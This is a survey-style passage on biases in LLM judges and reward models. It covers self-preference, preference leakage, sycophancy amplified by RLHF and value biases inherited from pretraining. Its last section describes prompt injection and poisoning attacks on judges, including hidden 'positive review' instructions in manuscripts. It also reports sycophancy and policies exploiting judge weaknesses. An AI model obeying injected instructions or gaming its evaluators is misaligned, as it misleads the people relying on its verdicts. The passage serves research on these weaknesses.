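In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for model families, which are groups of models that share a developer and a line of development. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from another model in its family.

The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available votes, while the other three judges gave the same answers 42.1%, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap for Qwen was also 7.6 points, with the Qwen judge giving Qwen answers 62.0% and the other judges giving them 54.4%. A simpler calculation, which compares each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, puts Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, but it mostly measures which family writes better answers.

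Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Adding human quality labels to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two annotators often disagreed. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in a top ten from the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points. The exact figures are a poor guide to current judges, because the models date from 2024 and the judges changed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

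Other experiments that compare judges on the same answers have mostly found self-preference too. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that process both images and text score one another's image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions after the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored. The adjusted scores show how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did.

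Not every judge favours its own answers. In *UDA* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 90% above what other judges gave them (GLM-4-Flash) to 38% below (GPT-4o). This method controls for quality, since every judge sees the same answers, but it treats the other judges' average as the correct rating. If the other judges all undervalue a good answer, a judge that wrote it and rates it correctly will seem biased.

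### Recognition and familiarity

One proposed cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models better at identifying their own text also preferred it more strongly. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, and later researchers have questioned how much self-preference there was to explain. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on news summaries with their correction, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, and its labels may not be neutral because it comes from the same company as both judges.

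What a judge is told about an answer's authorship affects how it rates the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* without using any text written by the models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale.

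Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices a higher average score than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (4.88 against 3.79), but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, an average gap of 0.18 points remained. It fell to zero when they removed two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The effect was also not significant in a separate analysis that kept all ten judges but allowed each its own degree of self-preference.

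The researchers then labelled each set of choices as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of its actual source. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points over the other label, and all ten judges scored choices higher with it. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label also raised overall scores, although it slightly lowered feasibility ratings. These results show that a judge can favour work it is told is its own, but not that judges work out the authorship of unlabelled answers.

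The other proposed cause is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) argues that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text that the judge model assigns a high probability. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity because it generates them by choosing words it rates as probable. This explanation doesn't require the model to recognise its own answers. If it is right, a judge should also favour answers from related models that write similarly.

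The measurements by Awuni and colleagues fit that prediction. The typical probability that judges gave to each token was about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. Coming from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35% before the researchers accounted for this difference, and by about 12% afterwards. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the family effect, but the experiment didn't manipulate familiarity, so some other shared feature could make answers both more predictable and more attractive to the judge.

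Chae and colleagues consider familiarity an unlikely cause in their experiment, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices but did not favour it. This is weak evidence against the perplexity explanation. All the story elements came from the same list, which removed most of the differences in wording that would make one answer more predictable than another.

Hiding names and labels may not remove this bias, because a judge can still favour a familiar style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges favoured their own medical answers without knowing who had written them, and revealing the writers' identities reduced the effect by about 8%. Removing labels still makes sense, given how strongly they affected scores in the story experiment.

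Breaking the decision into parts has produced mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked four biased judges to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, whereas asking for reasoning before a single verdict sometimes increased it. In the medical study, however, judges were no less biased with a rubric than without one.

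### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned to write like it. Many developers train smaller models, called students, on answers written by a stronger model, and then use a strong model to judge the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe the bias that arises when the model that wrote the training data is related to the judge. They identify three kinds of relationship:

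- **Same model:** GPT-4o writes the training answers and also judges the student.
- **Inheritance:** One of the two models was fine-tuned from the other, or trained on its output.
- **Same family:** The two are different versions or sizes of a model from one developer.

Their main experiment tested the case in which the same model generates the training data and acts as the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. They then compared the trained copies in pairs, using the three original models as judges.

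The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge:

score = ½ × [(W(i,i) − A(i,j)) / A(i,j) + (W(j,j) − A(j,i)) / A(j,i)].

W(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and A(i,j) is the average of the win rates that judges i and j give to that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the GPT-4o student 40%. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than the average of 50%. If Gemini also favours its own student by 20%, the leakage score is 20%.

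The table shows the scores, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Student's base model | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

Differences in the students' quality can't explain these scores, because both models judge the same answers. But every large score involves Gemini, and the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 pair shows almost no leakage. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore doesn't always give its student an advantage over a rival. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student.

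Leakage was stronger when related answers made up more of the training data, when the teacher and judge were more closely related, and when the questions were subjective. The smallest students also showed the most leakage, possibly because they learned their teacher's formatting and style more easily than its skill. Judges had difficulty recognising their students' answers, which suggests that leakage doesn't depend on recognition.

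This bias is difficult to avoid because most developers don't disclose all their training data. A team can choose a judge from a different company and still not know whether the model it is testing learned from that judge's answers. The bias may also have affected the earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that imitating GPT-4 works as well as training on its feedback. GPT-4 was both teacher and judge in the main comparison, so it may have favoured the models that imitated it.

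### Panels of judges

A common response to these biases is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict, but shared errors limit the gain, as they do for repeated votes from one judge. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of pairs, and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%. The majority is then wrong on 10.4% of pairs, about half as often as one judge. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as one judge.

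Most panels fall between these extremes. Yang, Hou and Yang's study of replacing judges used a statistical model of correlated votes that can be applied to this example. If the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.2, the majority is wrong 14.9% of the time, so nearly half the benefit is lost. If it is 0.5, the majority is wrong 18.4% of the time.

The repeated votes in Yang, Hou and Yang's own experiments were even more closely correlated. For panels of repeated votes, predictions that assumed independence were off from the real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Accounting for the correlation reduced those errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. They conclude from their mixed panels that combining model families isn't enough to make errors independent when all the judges use the same prompt.

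According to the summary by Awuni and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them. A panel of judges from different companies could therefore still lean towards the same answers if the judges behave alike.

The choice of judges on a panel affects the result even when no single judge dominates. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on a panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented families equally. Even a panel with equal representation favours answers from the families it includes. With four judges and an average family preference of 6.7 points, an answer from a model related to one judge gains about 1.7 points over an equally good answer from a model related to none. To the extent that a team knows which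 models are related, it can avoid this bias by leaving out any judge related to the model behind either answer.

Combining judges can still help when they are biased in different directions. Koyama and colleagues selected and weighted several judges of image captions, which reduced favouritism towards particular models without making the scores less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus, without using human labels. On 100 new prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that the method may make an already accurate judge slightly worse and may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

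*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a bias that adding more LLM judges wouldn't remove. When LLM judges rated how wordy a model's answers were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' length, compared with 0.44 for human raters, so people were apparently responding to something besides the number of words. The LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same answers did not. Without the human ratings for comparison, agreement among the LLM judges would have made their ratings look reliable.

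## Which biases come from people and which from pretraining

Judges can pick up biases from people or acquire them in other ways. Several of the biases that Ye and colleagues catalogue, such as the bandwagon effect, have names from human psychology, but the names don't show where the judges got them. Suppose a reward model prefers answers written as lists. The annotators who labelled its training data may like lists, in which case the model learned what they wanted. They may like lists only slightly, and training may have strengthened that preference. Or the base model may have favoured lists before it saw any labels.

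These explanations call for different remedies, and each needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether annotators like lists by showing people two versions of an answer that differ only in layout. To test whether training exaggerated that taste, they can compare the strength of the reward model's preference with people's, then check whether balancing the training data removes the excess. They can test whether the base model is responsible by training two reward models on the same labels but starting from different base models. If the two reward models then have different preferences, the labels alone can't explain the difference.

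### What annotators reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used human labels on 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset to test whether people prefer sycophantic answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer, with the other features held constant.

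Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that annotators would prefer an answer, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so these annotators rewarded agreement only weakly. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. However, some unmeasured quality that tends to accompany agreement could still explain the effect, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the features when it labeled the answers.

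A second experiment tested whether people would prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction. Each of 266 prompts stated a misconception. One answer corrected it and explained why it was wrong, while the other agreed with it. To make the second answer as convincing as possible, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

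The crowdworkers' mistakes more likely came from believing well-written falsehoods than from wanting to hear their own views confirmed, since they weren't the users whose beliefs the answers endorsed. If so, giving annotators time and tools to check facts might reduce sycophancy more than warning them about flattery.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. It preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time when the correction gave no details, so it may have been rewarding detail as well as agreement. Anthropic trained this reward model on both human and AI labels, which makes it harder to attribute the result to people.

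Annotators can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because refusals are obvious and factual errors take effort to find. Annotators agreed far more about refusals than about factual errors.

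The researchers then had models write 1,500 new texts, telling them to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. The crowdworkers who annotated the texts didn't see these instructions. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They judged that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

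Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately may not solve this, because their general impression of an answer can affect how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for other prompts as an attention check. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether the statements were true.

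Training on such labels could make models sound more confident without making them more accurate, but the direct evidence is limited. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. However, those models also differed in many other ways.

### People and judges on the same answers

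Researchers can separate human tastes from a judge's own by comparing how both respond to the same answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues did this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), using 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions that 102 researchers had compared. They had four open models judge the same pairs: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, which was trained specifically to compare answers. They then used a regression to estimate how an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer on some feature grew by one standard deviation.

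The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources (+1.8 points) but contained fewer citations (−3.5 points). All four judges also favoured a wider range of sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork preferred fewer citations much more strongly than the researchers did (−12.8 points), while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. The clearest difference between the researchers and the judges was in length. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant preference. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

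A judge with the same preferences as people can still show larger effects on every feature, because human votes can be noisier than a judge's and noise shrinks every measured effect. This could explain Skywork's results on citations, where both effects are nearly four times as large as people's. It doesn't explain why Gemma and Qwen favour length, since there is little sign that people do.

The human preference for fewer citations may also be related to the aversion to fake citations that Lukassen and colleagues found in current judges. The comparison is loose, because the citations in the scientific answers came from retrieved papers and the annotators, unlike the judges, could open the sources.

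### How training exaggerates what is in the labels

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used edited answers to measure directly how far models' preferences differ from people's. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. One jargon-filled answer about exercise, for instance, explained that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

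Four reward models scored the pairs, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, usually because they chose the version with more of it and people didn't. They disagreed with people least about lists, which both liked about equally. Soumik's two annotators had shown only a slight preference for markdown, so the human baseline depends on who judges and what they read.

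The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose by coin toss. A model can therefore match people's overall rate while mostly failing to predict which sycophantic answers they will choose.

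Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers call these labels human, but the collection combines several datasets, including one built specifically to counter known biases, so not every label is an ordinary annotator's choice.

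Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the edited pairs, but at −0.12 with people's. The reward models had learned to favor features that people slightly disliked when the rest of the answer stayed the same. This may be because expert answers in ordinary data contain both jargon and useful content. A reward model can learn to credit the jargon, and people notice the difference only when an edit separates the two. A reward model can therefore learn a bias from human data and favor a feature more than people want.

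Part of the apparent exaggeration comes from counting winners. Suppose people prefer jargon in 54% of pairs and a reward model learns this perfectly. It will score the jargon version only 0.16 higher, but it will do so in every pair, so a count of winners will show a 100% preference for jargon. The share of wins alone therefore can't measure how much a preference has grown, and the size of the score difference also matters for training. The reward models' preference for jargon is still an error, since people mostly preferred the plain version of the edited answers.

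Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and still labelled that answer as rejected. After training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, the reward models disagreed with people less often about vagueness (by 22.8 points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4). But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. On those two features, the original models had already chosen the altered version no more often than people did, so the counterexamples overcorrected them.

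This method has the same weakness as the judge training that Zhou and colleagues designed, because the feature appears only in losing answers. Developers need to know how much people like a feature before they train a model to avoid it. The average score on RewardBench hardly changed, so developers would not have noticed the overcorrection from that benchmark.

Training a policy on the reward can strengthen a preference further, even if the reward model has learned people's preference exactly. The largest effect that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found was about 6 points, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of 0.24. With the penalty for drift, τ, at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of answer over the alternative by 1.6. With τ at 0.1, it would multiply them by 11.

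Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, they divide the starting policy's answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/τ) is higher among the agreeing answers, where r is the reward and a smaller τ means heavier training. Light training favors the group with the higher average reward, but with heavy training a few very high rewards can outweigh the average.

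Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with a mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Among the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are so persuasive that they score 3, for an average of 0.3. Light training (τ = 2) reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. Heavier training (τ = 0.5) raises it to 85%, and nearly all of those answers are the persuasive ones. A developer who tested the reward model only on average answers, or the policy only after light training, would conclude that the problem was getting better. The effect disappears when the starting policy almost never agrees with the mistake, because training then has almost no agreeing answers to make more common.

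### What the base model already favours

Sharma, Tong and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Some later studies found it in base models, while others found it only after further training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training and found that this disagreement partly reflects two different behaviours.

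In one test, researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities, as well as whether the answer changed. Suppose a model gives its own answer 70% and B 10%, a ratio of 7 to 1, and the claim reduces this to 2 to 1. The answer stays the same, although the claim had a large effect. A model that started at 3 to 1 would have switched to B under the same influence. Counting changed answers therefore mixes up how easily a claim sways a model with how sure the model was to begin with.

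Every base model gave weight to such claims, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. The models had therefore learned to defer to authority before they saw any preference labels, presumably from their pretraining text. Many of the cues that sway judges, such as citations and claimed majorities, rely on similar trust, so part of judges' susceptibility to them could also come from pretraining. However, Yao and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on judging.

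In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training changed its answers more often than its base did. Some of those models had been trained only to imitate example answers, and not yet on preference pairs. Preference labels therefore can't be the only cause of this behaviour, although they may strengthen it.

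The word "sycophancy" covers agreeing with a falsehood, flattering a user and abandoning a correct answer. These behaviors may have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and points out that the studies don't examine how people perceive the models' answers.

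### Freedom and love

Reward models also start from a language model, and may keep some of its preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It examines ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers pose a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary to find the highest and lowest scores. An earlier study by several of the same researchers had done this for the ten models. One built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

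To test whether this held more generally, Christian and colleagues used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as expressing agency, meaning individual goals (such as "success" and "capability"), or communion, meaning ties to other people (such as "friends" and "relationships").

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores under any prompt. Some other differences did not reverse. Llama models ranked words about authority higher under both kinds of prompt, and Gemma models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity, so a general tendency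 to score those words highly could explain these differences.

Both model families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. Word probabilities in smaller members of the two families, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, showed the same split. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it existed before the developers' own preference training.

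They also searched the shared vocabulary for the tokens that most separate the two models, using the score

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q the probability that Llama gives it. A token with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama scores 0.63. One that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger ratio but scores almost zero, since neither model would ever write it. "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had almost the lowest, just above a piece of formatting code. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

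### How much preference data can undo

The models in that comparison had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. The Llama model came to score words such as "marriages" and "families" higher, while the Gemma model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors". After about a third of the training, the ranks settled, but a gap remained.

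In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove it. Results were similar with pairs from either of two datasets. A small team that tunes a reward model on a few thousand of its own labels would be far below 100,000.

The 100,000 threshold doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained in the largest run. During training on the 77,000 pairs, that gap didn't narrow and may have widened.

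A striking gap also remained between a Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those researchers used a different method, designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text. It may also have preserved the model's original preferences, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few to close the gap in ordinary training.

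Because the base models differed and the labels were identical, the labels can't explain the difference, which makes this good evidence of inheritance. The implications for longer answers are less certain. Scoring single words lets researchers find the true highest and lowest scores without sampling, but few users ask for the greatest thing ever in one word. Christian and colleagues note that an earlier search for high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens found similar patterns. Those answers are still much shorter than a page of career advice, where a bias toward freedom might affect whether the answer recommends moving abroad or staying near family. The experiments also measured reward scores, and a policy trained on those scores might show the difference strongly, weakly or not at all.

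This bias also can't be measured as an error rate, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, whereas people can say that an answer is too wordy. A developer may choose Llama or Gemma for its cost or benchmark scores and get a leaning towards one of these words without asking for it.

### Whose preferences a label records

Preferences from pretraining also come from people, in that people wrote most of the text and developers selected it. But those writers weren't judging which response was better, and they left no preference labels to examine. Annotators are easier to identify. Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain for four of their five features. The people who preferred fewer citations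 were researchers. These studies don't compare annotators from different countries, so the results can't show which of the preferences are cultural and shouldn't be treated as the tastes of people in general.

Instructions and working conditions also affect labels. The Anthropic crowdworkers, for example, rewarded evasive answers until the instructions changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked annotators to justify each choice in writing and warned that they would reject careless work. Annotators who are paid to label quickly may rely more on length and tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in an annotator's state are another source of bias, which a reward model could learn and training could amplify.

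A single label also hides disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer lists and 30% always prefer prose. If one annotator chosen at random labels each pair, lists win 70% of the time. Lists would also win 70% of the time if every annotator preferred them in the same 70% of cases, perhaps for instructions but not for letters of condolence. A model that learned when to use a list would satisfy everyone in this second scenario, but the divided annotators would need two different models or one that adapts to the user.

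The usual reward model can't distinguish the two cases unless the prompts reveal them. It scores lists about 0.85 higher. With τ at 0.5, a policy that had used lists half the time would use them 84% of the time, including for the people who dislike them. Taking the majority of three votes makes this worse, because lists then win 78% of the pairs and the score difference rises to 1.29. Majority votes reduce careless errors, but here they exaggerate a real difference in taste before any model has trained on the labels. Developers could at least see the split if they kept the individual votes and some record of who cast them.

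### Biases without an evident human source

Some biases are hard to trace to annotators. Judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them, which can give an advantage to answers from their own model family. An annotator reading the same unlabelled answer has no obvious reason to favour it for wording that Yi or Qwen would be likely to produce. Position bias may not come from annotators either. Order can also influence people, but a shared human habit should have pushed all the typed decision models in the same direction, and some favoured the first answer while others favoured the second.

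The source of the bias toward vague answers is less clear. The reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did, but the labels in the training sample correlated with vagueness about as much as people's choices on the edited pairs did. The labels therefore don't obviously explain the models' preference, which could come from the base models or from some feature of the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure. Counterexamples still removed much of the bias, so their success doesn't show that the original preference data caused it.

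## Deliberate manipulation of automated judges

Someone who knows that a judge gives higher scores to markdown can use it to raise the score of a poor answer, and any other style bias can be exploited in the same way. Other methods depend less on these biases. An author can put instructions to the judge inside the text it is judging, and someone with access to the training data or the rubric can change verdicts on texts they have never seen. Anyone who stands to benefit from a verdict has a reason to try such methods, including a company on a leaderboard, a job applicant whose CV a model screens, or a researcher whose paper a model reviews.

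### Who can influence a verdict

The author of the judged text has the least access. Authors control one answer, essay or paper, and usually can't see the judge's prompt or the competing entries. (A policy in training is also an author in this sense, and can exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it.)

People who supply the judge's training data can affect every verdict it later gives. They include annotators, people whose web pages end up in the data, and anyone who publishes a finished judge for others to download. Whoever writes the rubric, or any other part of the judge's prompt, can do the same without access to the model or its data.

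Authors can influence a language model judge because it reads their text together with its instructions. In the bookstore example, GPT-4 received its instructions, the user's question and both assistants' answers as one sequence of tokens. A developer can add labels to show where each answer begins and ends, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned to follow instructions, and it isn't guaranteed to follow only the developer's. A human examiner who finds a note in an exam script asking for full marks knows that the candidate wrote it, but a model has to work out from context who wrote an instruction, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Security researchers call inserting instructions into the text a model reads prompt injection.

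A text can also mislead a judge without containing instructions, for example through a false citation or an argument that only looks complete. This kind of manipulation is harder to defend against because a filter that searches for instructions won't detect it.

### What researchers have shown

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. Only eight of those examine attacks on a judge. Most of the others use judges to evaluate something else, such as code or reports of cyberattacks.

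The survey divides attacks into those made before the judge is in use and those made afterwards. In the first group, altering as little as 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. Small changes to a rubric's wording lowered a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the validation benchmark hardly changed.

In tests, injected instructions succeeded in an average of 50% to 68% of attempts on open models, and in 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Superficial changes to a text made safety judges miss harmful content, and some answers with no content received credit. In 2024, researchers showed that a model giving the same uninformative answer to every question could top automatic leaderboards.

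These numbers are only a rough guide. Some differ between the survey's text and its summary table, such as the share of toxic content that a poisoned judge passed as safe (83.9% or 89%). Many of the judges are also models from 2023 and 2024. The experiments show that the weaknesses exist, but not how often anyone exploits them.

There is even less evidence on how to protect judges from manipulation. The survey's chapter on mitigation covers three systems, none of which protects a judge from a manipulated text. One detects whether a model produced a score, another finds misused custom chatbots, and the third explains flaws in software.

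### Hidden instructions in research papers

Manipulation outside the laboratory is well documented in peer review. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript to a social media post and a paper from late 2024. Both were meant to expose AI reviewers' vulnerability to such instructions.

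In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints, manuscripts posted online before formal review, contained instructions asking AI tools for a favourable review. The authors had hidden these instructions from human readers by using white or extremely small type. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States.

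For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for similar wording and found it in 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three specified most of the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. The real number of such papers is probably higher, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

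A hidden instruction has no effect unless a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Many reviewers apparently do. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* cites an estimate that AI probably wrote 21% of the reviews at one 2025 conference. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Neither Lin nor Nikkei Asia shows that a hidden instruction got any of the papers accepted.

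One author, a KAIST professor, told Nikkei Asia that the practice was inappropriate and that the paper, which was due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. Another, a Waseda professor, defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin objects that such a check doesn't need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a completely different paper would expose the reviewer just as well, but all of these instructions asked for something that would help the author.

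In a 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), ICML similarly called hidden instructions misconduct when authors intend them to win a favourable review, even though it had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. ICML compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to accept it. It allows hidden instructions that only detect AI use.

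Other conferences were enforcing the principle before all of them had put it in their policies. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, quotes an author whose paper was rejected by a major conference for containing a hidden prompt. The conference's policy hadn't explicitly forbidden hidden prompts, and the author had added this one without consulting the co-authors.

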